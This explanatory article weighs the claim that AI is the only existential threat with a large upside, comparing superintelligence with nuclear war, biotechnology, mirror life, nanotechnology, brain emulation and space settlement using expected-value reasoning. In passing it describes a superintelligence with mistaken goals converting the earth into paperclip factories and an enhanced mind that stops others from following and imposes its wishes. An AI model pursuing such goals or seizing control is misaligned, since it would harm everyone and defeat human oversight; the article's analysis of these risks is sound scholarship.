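# The Upside of Superintelligence Compared with Other Existential Threats

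## What is the claim that AI is the only existential threat with a large upside?

The claim is that, of all the dangers that could end human civilization, only artificial intelligence could also bring large benefits. An asteroid strike or a nuclear war would bring nothing good to offset the deaths. A machine far more intelligent than any human might also kill everyone, but it might instead cure diseases, make people much richer and help them deal with the other dangers. Those who accept the claim usually conclude that humanity should simply try to prevent the other catastrophes, but that with AI it has to weigh the possible catastrophe against the possible benefit, and some risk may be worth taking.

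The idea developed between about 2000 and 2010 in a small literature on the border of philosophy and futurism. It has several versions, some much easier to defend than others.

### Existential catastrophes and their opposite

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002) to separate these dangers from disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a long world war fought with conventional weapons or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. A world dictatorship that never falls would count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died when it began.

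A definition of existential catastrophe that includes the word "permanently" can exclude events that should count. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and leaves a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, yet the takeover was surely the kind of event the concept is meant to cover. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) therefore defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. On this definition, the takeover was a catastrophe when it happened, even if people later escaped.

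Escaping the dictatorship would raise the expected value of the future about as much as the takeover lowered it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called such an event, the opposite of an existential catastrophe, an existential eucatastrophe. They took the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. Their past example is the origin of life. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) specified that the gain must be comparable to, or greater than, the whole expected value that humanity's future already had. Greaves listed three possible future cases: the settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people.

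A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. This definition excludes Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess. It also excludes companies and the scientific community, which Bostrom thought were too loosely integrated to count as single intellects.

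"Singularity" is a vaguer word. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a paper for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts that later writers called it the singularity. The word now usually means a period of extremely fast change driven by self-improving machines. Bostrom's narrower "singularity hypothesis" of 2003 is that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Economists also use the word in a technical sense, to mean that consumption goes to infinity in finite time.

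### Expected value, and whose interests count

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An example with invented numbers shows why an upside matters so much. Extinction has a value of 0, and humanity's future without superintelligence has a value of 100. A 10 per cent chance of an asteroid strike that causes extinction lowers the expected value to 0.9 × 100 = 90. A smaller chance lowers it less, but the risk of a strike can never raise it above 100.

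Now suppose that building superintelligence leads either to extinction or to a future worth 1,000. With the same 10 per cent chance of extinction, the expected value of building it is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, nine times the value of abstaining. Building remains the better choice until the chance of extinction reaches 90 per cent, where its expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, the same as abstaining. This 90 per cent is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still worthwhile in a given model. If B is the value of the future without superintelligence and G the value of a good future with it, the cutoff in this simple model is 1 − B/G. The cutoff is very sensitive to G, dropping from 90 per cent to 20 per cent if the good future is worth 125 instead of 1,000.

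By the same arithmetic, whether success counts as a eucatastrophe depends on how likely it already was. Suppose that superintelligence is certain to arrive and that success and extinction are equally likely. The expected value of the future is then 500. Success would add another 500, as much as the future was already worth, so it meets Greaves's condition. But if success was already 95 per cent likely, the expected value was 950 and success adds only 50, though failure would still be an existential catastrophe. Greaves makes the general point that when a good outcome is close to certain, only its failure is an event of existential size. A confident optimist about AI therefore has less reason than a worried observer to call its success a eucatastrophe.

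All these numbers depend on whose interests are counted. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now, or who will exist whichever option humanity chooses. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts existing lives short, and superintelligence is good mainly if it makes those lives longer or better. The impersonal view also counts people who would exist only if humanity survives, so extinction also means losing every life that would have followed. That loss may be vastly larger than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

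The choice between these views can change which events count as disasters. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if a "desirable" future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth arrival at an advanced civilization eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would have died before it came. He left the question open.

The choice of baseline raises a related difficulty. An upside here is the benefit of a development that goes well, compared with not having the development at all. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk measures loss against the best that humanity could achieve, so missing a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "technological arrest", in which humanity never manages the transition to a far more advanced state. Someone who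 starts from that list will find it hard to regard remaining without superintelligence as safe.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to this framing, arguing that the dominant approach defines existential risk as the loss of very large quantities of value, based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. Their objection weakens any argument that humanity must build superintelligence if that argument relies on the definition alone. It is less effective against the comparison between threats, because a critic can restate that comparison using human extinction on one side and health, wealth and length of life on the other.

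### How the claim arose

The modern debate began with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which did not single out AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. He observed that their products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves, and that small groups could misuse them without rare materials or large facilities. Yet he also wrote that each technology offers "untold promise". Robotics might bring near immortality, genetic engineering might soon treat most diseases, and nanotechnology could address still more. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had prompted Joy's worry, replied in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical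 guidelines and oversight instead. His reply also concerned self-replicating technologies in general.

People who wanted to bring about the singularity were forming a different view. *The Plan to Singularity*, an early strategy document by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, named AI as the best candidate for creating the singularity and nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. It presented AI mainly as the way out of that danger.

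Bostrom's 2002 survey falls between the two. It ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and a badly programmed superintelligence. In a footnote, Bostrom granted that nanotechnology could greatly benefit medicine, the environment and the economy, but set those benefits aside because the paper was about dangers. Bostrom also recommended getting superintelligence early because it would help reduce other risks, but called it "one of" several technologies that would do so, along with information technology, surveillance and the enhancement of human intelligence.

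Bostrom went further in his 2003 paper, writing that it was hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, including disease, poverty, environmental destruction and ageing. He also warned that its makers might build it to serve only themselves or make a mistake in its goals. In the paper's well-known example, a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

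Bostrom argued that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will probably have to take the gamble at some point. A superintelligence that turned out well could reduce the other existential risks, including the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive that and then face superintelligence anyway. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

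Much depends on the first step, because if humanity could refrain from building superintelligence for good, the gamble would be optional and its upside would have to justify it. The conclusion also favors hurrying, which is in tension with taking care. If a later attempt would be safer, the benefit of facing the dangers in the right order has to outweigh the safety lost by hurrying.

Five years later Yudkowsky (2008) named both sides in the title of a chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky proposed deciding which of two dangerous technologies should come first by asking whether success with one would help with the other. The chapter argues that a well-behaved AI should help people cope with nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not help make AI well behaved, and the huge computing power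 it might supply would make a dangerous AI easier to build. Yudkowsky added that success with AI should help with nearly any other problem.

However, the chapter does not treat AI as unique in this respect. Yudkowsky thought that successfully enhancing human intelligence would also help with AI and other technologies, and that a human enhanced far beyond the normal range would be a global catastrophic risk too. He preferred to work on AI partly because he expected biology to take too long.

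The sentence closest to the modern claim comes from the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper. Yudkowsky and colleagues read Joy's worry as a case for global regulation and restriction, and replied that appropriately designed AI could offer "similarly enormous benefits". They named the eradication of disease, the avoidance of long-term nuclear risks, and richer, more meaningful lives. The web version, MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that one technology could do this much because human ingenuity is the bottleneck in all three areas. Both versions also predict that the prospect of such benefits would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. That prediction concerns how governments and companies behave, so it could be true even if the benefits never came. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) likewise wrote that friendly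 AI could avert catastrophe and also do "enormous good".

No known early text calls AI the only existential threat with an upside. The founding authors made the weaker claims that AI's benefits could be as enormous as its dangers and that AI would help against other dangers. Joy and Bostrom also acknowledged that the other dangerous technologies had benefits. The word "only" seems to be a later simplification that perhaps spread in conversation before anyone defended it in print.

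Some people still see AI as both a threat and an opportunity. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but says that, if handled correctly, it could also help humanity face such challenges. But the upside now gets less attention than it once did. In *Positive visions for AI*, Rudolf and Florence write that AI safety began among people who were aiming for an intelligence explosion and the colonization of the universe. Visions of the upside became less ambitious as the technology came nearer, partly because those who thought extinction was likely focused on avoiding it.

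The newest version of the argument, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality, and the paper takes a person-affecting stance. In 2003 the case for haste rested largely on other existential risks, but by 2026 it could rest on the mortality of everyone now alive. The paper's forum edition notes that Bostrom had also planned an impersonal analysis but deferred it to future work that may never appear.

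### Three things "upside" can mean

Comparisons between AI and other threats often go wrong because "upside" refers to different things on the two sides.

"Existential threat" can refer to the catastrophic event itself. In this sense, nuclear war, an asteroid strike and an AI that exterminates humanity all have no upside. However, Greaves notes that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient. Few people would call that an upside for humanity, and it would not benefit anyone who died.

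The claim can refer to the technology behind the event. In this sense AI has a great deal to offer, but nuclear physics and biotechnology also have uses, while an asteroid has no technology behind it. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that nuclear reactors have no chance of destroying the planet, but in practice it may be very hard to have the peaceful technology without the weapons.

"Upside" can also refer to the benefit of averting the event. Preventing an asteroid strike saves the entire future that the strike would have destroyed. In the earlier example, removing the 10 per cent risk raises the expected value from 90 to 100, but it can't raise it above 100. Every existential threat has an upside in this sense, equal to the expected loss from the threat.

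The popular contrast between AI and nuclear war compares a technology with an event. A fair comparison would put AI beside nuclear technology, or extermination by AI beside nuclear war. Some of the contrast remains even then, because creating a superintelligence is a single event that could turn out well or badly, whereas people don't start nuclear wars to gain the benefits of nuclear technology, such as cheap electricity. The makers of a superintelligence may not know which outcome they will get until after they have created it.

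### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that AI is the only existential threat with any upside. This is false in the first and third senses of "upside", because in those senses AI is no different from the other threats. In the second sense, any other existential threat that arises from a technology people have good reason to want would refute it. The remaining questions are how much good nuclear and biological technologies have done or could do, and whether people can have that good without the part that creates the danger.

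A more careful version of the claim is that only AI has an upside as large as its downside. This is the natural reading of "similarly enormous benefits". In Greaves's vocabulary, it means that superintelligence is the only development that could be either an existential catastrophe or an existential eucatastrophe. Modest benefits from other technologies would not refute it, because a counterexample would have to be both dangerous enough and beneficial enough. The obvious candidates are the other two items on Greaves's list, space settlement and human enhancement. Yudkowsky's remark about enhanced humans suggests that enhancement, at least, might qualify on both counts.

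Evidence on this version of the claim has to include estimates of how good a future with superintelligence could be, and for whom. Someone who takes a person-affecting view weighs one lifetime's gains against one lifetime's losses. Someone who takes an impersonal view needs a reason to think that the far future would be much better with superintelligence than without it, because humanity might reach much of the same future more slowly without it. The probabilities of the benefit and the loss also matter as much as their sizes. If the benefit were as large as the loss but only a tenth as likely, the gamble would be a bad one.

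A third version holds that AI is the only existential threat that would also reduce the others. In the example with a good future worth 125, the risk cutoff was 20 per cent, assuming that a world without superintelligence was perfectly safe. If such a world instead has a 20 per cent chance of extinction from other causes, and a successful superintelligence would arrive in time to remove that chance entirely, the value of abstaining falls from 100 to 80 and the cutoff rises to 36 per cent.

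The word "only" is again the weak part of the claim. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists several helpful technologies and mentions that a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid, which makes nuclear weapons a defence against one existential risk and the source of another. Superintelligence might still differ because it could help against many more risks, whereas a bomb is of no use against a pandemic. Whether it would do so in practice depends on how large the other risks are, how much of each it could remove, and how much less capable AI systems raise those risks in the meantime.

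## Do other existential threats offer a comparable upside?

Some other existential threats do offer a comparable upside, if their supporters are right. Settling space, enhancing human intelligence and copying human minds into computers could each change the future about as much as superintelligence, and each could also end badly. Biotechnology has a smaller potential upside, though it may give people alive today much of what they hope to get from AI.

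The threats can be compared by asking what people gain if things go well, how large that gain is relative to the possible loss, and whether the benefit is separable, meaning that people can have it without the part of the technology that creates the existential risk. A separable benefit gives nobody a reason to accept that risk. For example, if a country can get electricity from reactors without building warheads, the electricity doesn't justify the warheads.

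The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, applies this to technology in general, including genetic engineering and nanotechnology, arguing that the understanding that lets people improve the world also lets them damage it. If so, AI differs from other powerful technologies only in degree. But people would lose much more by giving up the dangerous part of some technologies than of others.

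### Natural disasters and nuclear war

The asteroid linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs was 10 to 15 kilometres across, according to Bostrom's 2002 survey. Mammals, including the ancestors of humans, benefited by spreading into the space the dinosaurs left, but the species that died gained nothing. A supervolcanic eruption offers no better upside. The hot rock under a volcano can drive a geothermal power station, but this doesn't require an eruption.

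Natural pandemics have sometimes left survivors better off. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and wages in England later rose because labour was scarce. Nobody would choose a plague to raise wages, and a pandemic that killed everyone would leave no survivors to benefit.

Nuclear war has no upside either, though people disagree about whether it is an existential threat. Bostrom included it because nobody can be sure that humanity would survive, or that survivors could rebuild an industrial civilization with the easily reached coal and oil already used up. But Carl Shulman, a co-author of the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, wrote in a 2012 reply to Wei Dai's forum post *Against “AI risk”* that experts on nuclear winter had told him extinction was very unlikely even in a global nuclear war. He expected survivors to recover lost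 technology.

People weighed a possible end of the world against a benefit before AI, when they tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. Before the test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The builders judged the danger remote and went ahead in order to win a war. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because a risk depends on what people know at the time.

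### Deterrence, energy and asteroid deflection

Nuclear weapons may also have kept the peace. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that they make governments cautious, and that their gradual spread might do more good than harm. John Mueller replied in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and the destruction another conventional war would cause would have deterred the great powers anyway.

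Even if Waltz is right, the benefit is small next to the possible loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deterrence prevents a conventional war that would certainly have killed 100 million people, but creates some chance of a nuclear war that kills all eight billion. Someone who counts only people now alive should accept this trade-off if the chance is below 1.25 per cent (100 million divided by eight billion). Someone who also counts future generations would insist on a far lower chance. The benefit also can't be separated from the risk, since deterrence works only if the weapons could be used. Bostrom mentions that a government may even gain an advantage by making its own control systems riskier, because this makes its threats more believable.

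The benefits of nuclear technology are easier to separate from its dangers. More than twenty countries run power reactors without having nuclear weapons, although the plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. That benefit is large, but far smaller than the harm of an existential catastrophe.

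Fossil fuels brought a much larger upside. They powered the industrial growth of the past two centuries, during which average life expectancy roughly doubled. The existential danger on Bostrom's list is a runaway greenhouse effect, like the one that may have heated Venus to about 450 °C. Most climate scientists think carbon dioxide from human activity is very unlikely to cause one. The benefit of fossil fuels comes from the energy, not the carbon dioxide, and people can increasingly get that energy from sunlight, wind and uranium. Replacing fossil fuels takes money and time, but it doesn't require anyone to give up an industrial economy.

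Asteroid deflection is an unusual case because the technology is meant to remove an existential risk. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro had warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course could also push one onto it. They worried that misuse might be more likely than a natural impact of the same size, because such impacts are so rare. But an asteroid makes a poor weapon for most purposes, because it is slow to arrive and other countries can easily see it coming. The benefit of deflection can't exceed the value of removing the natural risk, and part of that benefit is available without the risk of misuse. Telescopes can find and track dangerous asteroids without giving anyone the means to move them, and governments could wait for a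 real threat before building a deflector, if the warning came early enough.

### Biotechnology

Biotechnology has a much larger upside, above all longer healthy lives. The economists Andrew Scott and Martin Ellison and the biologist David Sinclair estimated in 2021 that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth about $38 trillion to Americans. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, disputed that much longer lives would be better, arguing that people take life seriously partly because it ends.

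The size of this benefit depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, a cure for ageing would be worth a large share of what superintelligence could offer, since most people now alive stand to gain more from extra years of life than from anything else. A cure matters less on the impersonal view, because one generation's extra decades are small compared with the whole future.

The danger is an engineered disease. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that, according to Bostrom, killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Bostrom expected genetic medicine to produce better vaccines, but saw no guarantee that defence would keep pace with attack. Shulman thought biology posed a smaller existential risk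 than AI, partly because lesser outbreaks would prompt governments to prepare for worse ones.

Most of medicine doesn't require anyone to make a disease deadlier, so we can get much of the benefit of biology without that danger. We can't separate the two completely, because the same published findings and laboratory methods can be used to treat diseases or to make them deadlier. In one area of biology, however, we can separate them almost completely.

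### Mirror life, a danger that biology can give up

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Life on Earth almost always uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA and RNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and these molecules would all have to be reversed at once. A laboratory might be able to make one, but nobody has done so yet.

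*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis promoted the idea in their book *Regenesis*. They hoped for a separate industrial biology, immune to infection and decay, that scientists could experiment on safely because it would not interact with other life.

In December 2024 Church joined 37 other scientists in warning that nobody should create mirror life. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that the isolation that made mirror bacteria attractive would also make them dangerous. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into fragments, a step that normally helps trigger antibodies. The immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that regularly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut,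 but mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them.

Mirror bacteria would not necessarily starve either. Many bacteria, including the common laboratory species *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions could too. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. A designer could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and somebody could deliberately remove it. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem.

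People would lose little by not creating mirror bacteria. The bacteria could produce mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already synthesize many of these molecules without mirror cells. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. *Mirror Life Threats*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, finds no practical benefit. Adamala and colleagues therefore asked for an end to work aimed at creating mirror organisms, but for no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules.

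Under the simple formula for the risk cutoff, 1 − B/G, a small benefit justifies only a small risk. If mirror bacteria would make a good future one part in a thousand better, then B is 100, G is 100.1, and the cutoff is about 0.1 per cent. Someone who thought the alarm was probably mistaken, and put the chance of extinction at only 1 per cent, should still refuse to create them.

Scientists and funders have mostly acted on the warning without waiting for laws. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that several American funders have since refused to support such work, that scientists at a 2025 conference at Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. No moratorium was in place by February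 2026, but researchers who work on the problem wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

Some scientists think the alarm has gone too far. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (MIT Technology Review, April 2026) quotes Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who makes mirror molecules, as saying that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others consider it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* notes that mammals would have some defence, since a vaccine has produced antibodies against the outer coat of anthrax bacteria, which contains right-handed amino acids. Participants at a September 2025 workshop, summarized in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), held varied views of the threat,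 and one said that significant evidence was lacking.

The critics mainly defend mirror molecules, so the practical dispute is over where to stop. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that makes proteins in cells. It could produce mirror drugs cheaply in a test tube, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Banning mirror organisms would give up almost no benefits, while banning mirror ribosomes would give up real ones. Nearly all of biology would continue under either ban.

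Mirror life was unusually easy to give up. It was at least a decade away, no industry depended on it, and *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes it as a minor, thinly funded field. At a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Adam Day of the United Nations University observed that technologies often attract serious regulation only after markets depend on them. The example shows that people can give up part of a promising science, but not that they would if the dangerous part were also the profitable one.

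### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined using nanotechnology to build molecular machines. These machines would assemble products atom by atom, making most goods extremely cheap, and would repair the damage that ageing does inside cells. If this worked, people alive today might gain nearly as much as they would from a successful superintelligence.

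Researchers dispute whether molecular manufacturing can work. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that the "fingers" of a molecular assembler would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler answered that the design didn't need fingers, and that ribosomes already build complicated molecules to order. The US National Academies concluded in a 2006 review that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing would perform.

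The best-known danger is "grey goo", tiny machines that escape, copy themselves and consume living things. This danger can largely be separated from the technology's benefits. Bostrom explained that engineers could use machines that don't copy themselves, keep them in sealed containers or make them need a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories wouldn't need free-roaming replicators.

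Weapons are a harder problem, because a factory that can make almost anything cheaply can also make weapons cheaply. Bostrom thought that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it. He also cited an argument that nanotechnology would give two rival states strong reasons to keep arming and to strike first in a crisis. Shulman read much of the same literature but did not find the existential risk very large. Nanotechnology's upside and risk may well both be large enough for the comparison, but only if Drexler was right about the engineering.

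### Emulated and enhanced minds

Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. If the copy is conscious and counts as the same person, emulation could let people outlive their bodies. It could also greatly speed up research and economic growth, because computers could run many copies at once, each much faster than a biological brain. Economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) predicts that an economy of emulated workers would double about every month. But the philosopher John Searle denied that running the right program is enough to produce a mind. If he was right, a person who "uploads" dies and leaves behind a convincing imitation.

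Brain emulation is far away. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. The dangers of emulation resemble those of AI. Bostrom described an emulated person who becomes smarter, uses the extra intelligence to become smarter still, and stops anyone else from following. The future would then reflect one selfish person's wishes, and in the worst case would be "worse than worthless". Hanson expected most emulated workers to earn barely enough to pay for their own computing, because employers could copy them so cheaply. Fast copying produces both the abundance and the danger, so we could get little of the upside without the danger.

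Genetic enhancement would work more slowly. Parents using in vitro fertilization could choose the embryo whose genes predict the highest intelligence. In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos might add about 11 or 12 IQ points, and that repeated selection over several generations of laboratory-grown cells could add far more. In 2019 the geneticist Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the genetic predictors then available would add only about 2.5 points.

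Shulman and Bostrom's repeated selection is the version whose upside might rival that of superintelligence, because a generation of people far more able than any scientist in history could make many of the discoveries that people now hope to get from AI. Critics worry about how these people would use their ability. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that improving intelligence without improving morality would make it easier for someone to cause a global catastrophe. Nielsen makes a similar point about brain-computer interfaces and other aids to intelligence, which some people hope will protect humanity from AI. Inherited disease can be prevented without raising intelligence, but raising intelligence also gives people more power.

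### Space settlement, world government and contact with aliens

Supporters of space settlement, including Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, have presented it as insurance, because people living elsewhere would survive an asteroid or pandemic that killed everyone on Earth. On the impersonal view the upside is far larger, because other planets and stars could support vastly more lives than Earth can. Greaves listed space settlement as a possible existential eucatastrophe for this reason. On the person-affecting view settlement offers little, since hardly anyone now alive would go.

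The political scientist Daniel Deudney disputes even the insurance argument. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argued that space settlement would raise existential risk. Settlers able to move asteroids could bombard the Earth, distant colonies might fight one another with no authority above them, and their inhabitants might evolve into separate and hostile species. He wanted humanity to give up colonization and concentrate on space activities that help protect the Earth and limit its weapons. Weather satellites and telescopes don't require settlement, but the benefit that matters on the impersonal view requires spreading across many worlds, which would create distant societies that a civilization may be unable to control. Bostrom mentions a related danger, that colonists competing to spread fastest could burn up the resources of space.

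A world government could end wars between states and enforce bans on dangerous technologies. Albert Einstein campaigned for one after 1945 as the only protection against nuclear war. The economist Bryan Caplan opposed one in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, because a totalitarian world state would have no foreign rivals to outcompete it and no free countries to inspire or shelter its opponents. Bostrom also feared that a world government with advanced surveillance or mind control could become permanent and halt progress. International cooperation through treaties and agencies can provide some of the benefits, as it did in eradicating smallpox. But guaranteeing peace requires an authority that nobody can defy, which would be very hard to remove if it turned bad.

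Contact with extraterrestrial intelligence has perhaps the widest range of outcomes. Carl Sagan hoped that an older civilization might teach humanity how to survive its own technology, while Hawking compared contact to the arrival of Columbus, which turned out badly for Native Americans. The gain and the loss could both match those of superintelligence. But humanity can't bring contact about at will, and Bostrom thought it very unlikely any time soon. People can choose whether to broadcast or only listen. Listening could still provide most of the knowledge that contact might offer without revealing Earth's position, though a message could contain harmful instructions.

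### Do the strongest rivals count as AI?

In a 2012 post, Wei Dai asked why people worried about "AI risk" and not about other ways a singularity could go wrong, such as crowds of impoverished brain emulations. Shulman replied that most items on Dai's list were forms of AI risk, since standard definitions of artificial intelligence include brain emulations. A defender of the claim could extend this reply to human enhancement, arguing that emulation and enhancement have a vast upside because they too would produce minds greater than human, and so are more examples of the same exception.

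That reply is partly right. Without them the list of rivals is much shorter, and it seems reasonable that intelligence should produce the largest gains and dangers. But Dai pointed out that most people who hear "AI risk" think of something narrower, and that Yudkowsky himself had used "AI" in a sense that excluded emulations. An enhanced human isn't an AI in any ordinary sense either. The reply also leaves out space settlement and world government, neither of which requires greater intelligence.

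If what matters is greater intelligence in general, the upside is no longer a reason to build AI in particular. Someone who wants greater minds could prefer the slower genetic route, which would give each generation time to notice mistakes.

### The threats compared

| Threat or technology | Gain if it goes well | Gain next to the possible loss | Is the benefit separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike, supereruption, natural pandemic | None for humanity as a whole | Negligible | Nothing to separate |
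| Nuclear weapons | Possibly fewer large wars | Much smaller | No, deterrence needs the weapons |
| Nuclear power | Electricity, cleaner air | Much smaller | Mostly |
| Fossil fuels | Industrial wealth | Very large, but mostly already received | Yes, through other energy sources |
| Asteroid deflection | Removal of a small natural risk | No larger than that risk | Partly, through tracking |
| Biotechnology in general | Longer, healthier lives | Large for people now alive, smaller if future people count | Mostly |
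| Mirror life | Another way to make mirror molecules | Tiny | Almost entirely |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Cheap goods, repair of ageing cells | Possibly comparable, if it works | Runaway replication yes, weapons no |
| Whole brain emulation | Survival after bodily death, very fast growth | Possibly comparable | Hardly |
| Genetic enhancement | Faster progress in every field | Possibly comparable over generations | Disease prevention yes, greater intelligence no |
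| Space settlement | Insurance, vastly more future lives | Comparable if future people count | Satellites yes, settlement no |
| World government | Lasting peace | Large, mainly through lower risks | Partly, through treaties |
| Contact with extraterrestrials | Knowledge from an older civilization | Possibly comparable, but not ours to choose | Partly, by listening only |

Fossil fuels and biotechnology have already done people a great deal of good, so the strongest version of the claim, that AI is the only existential threat with any upside, is false.

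The more careful claim, that only AI has an upside as large as its downside, is probably false too, though the case against it is less certain. For someone who counts future generations, the clearest counterexample is space settlement, which doesn't require minds greater than ours. For someone who counts only people now alive, the best candidates are brain emulation and nanotechnology, whose benefits are still speculative. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, of the developments that could turn out this good or this bad, superintelligence is the one large companies are now racing to build.

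The third version is that only AI would also reduce the other threats. This is false as worded, because vaccines reduce the danger from pandemics, a world government could prevent nuclear war, and settlements on other worlds would protect humanity against an asteroid. But each of these reduces only some of the dangers, so superintelligence could still be exceptional in how many it would reduce.

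## Would superintelligence lower the other existential risks?

A superintelligence that did what people wanted could probably lower the risk of war, pandemics and several other catastrophes. Whether that is a reason to build one soon depends on how large those risks are and how quickly researchers can make AI safer. AI also seems to be raising some of these risks already, before superintelligence exists.

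### Risks that build up and risks taken once

A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid collision. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is an extra year for it to happen. A transition risk is a one-off risk that people take when they move from one condition to another. Bostrom, who popularized the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called this a step risk. Building the first superintelligence is the usual example.

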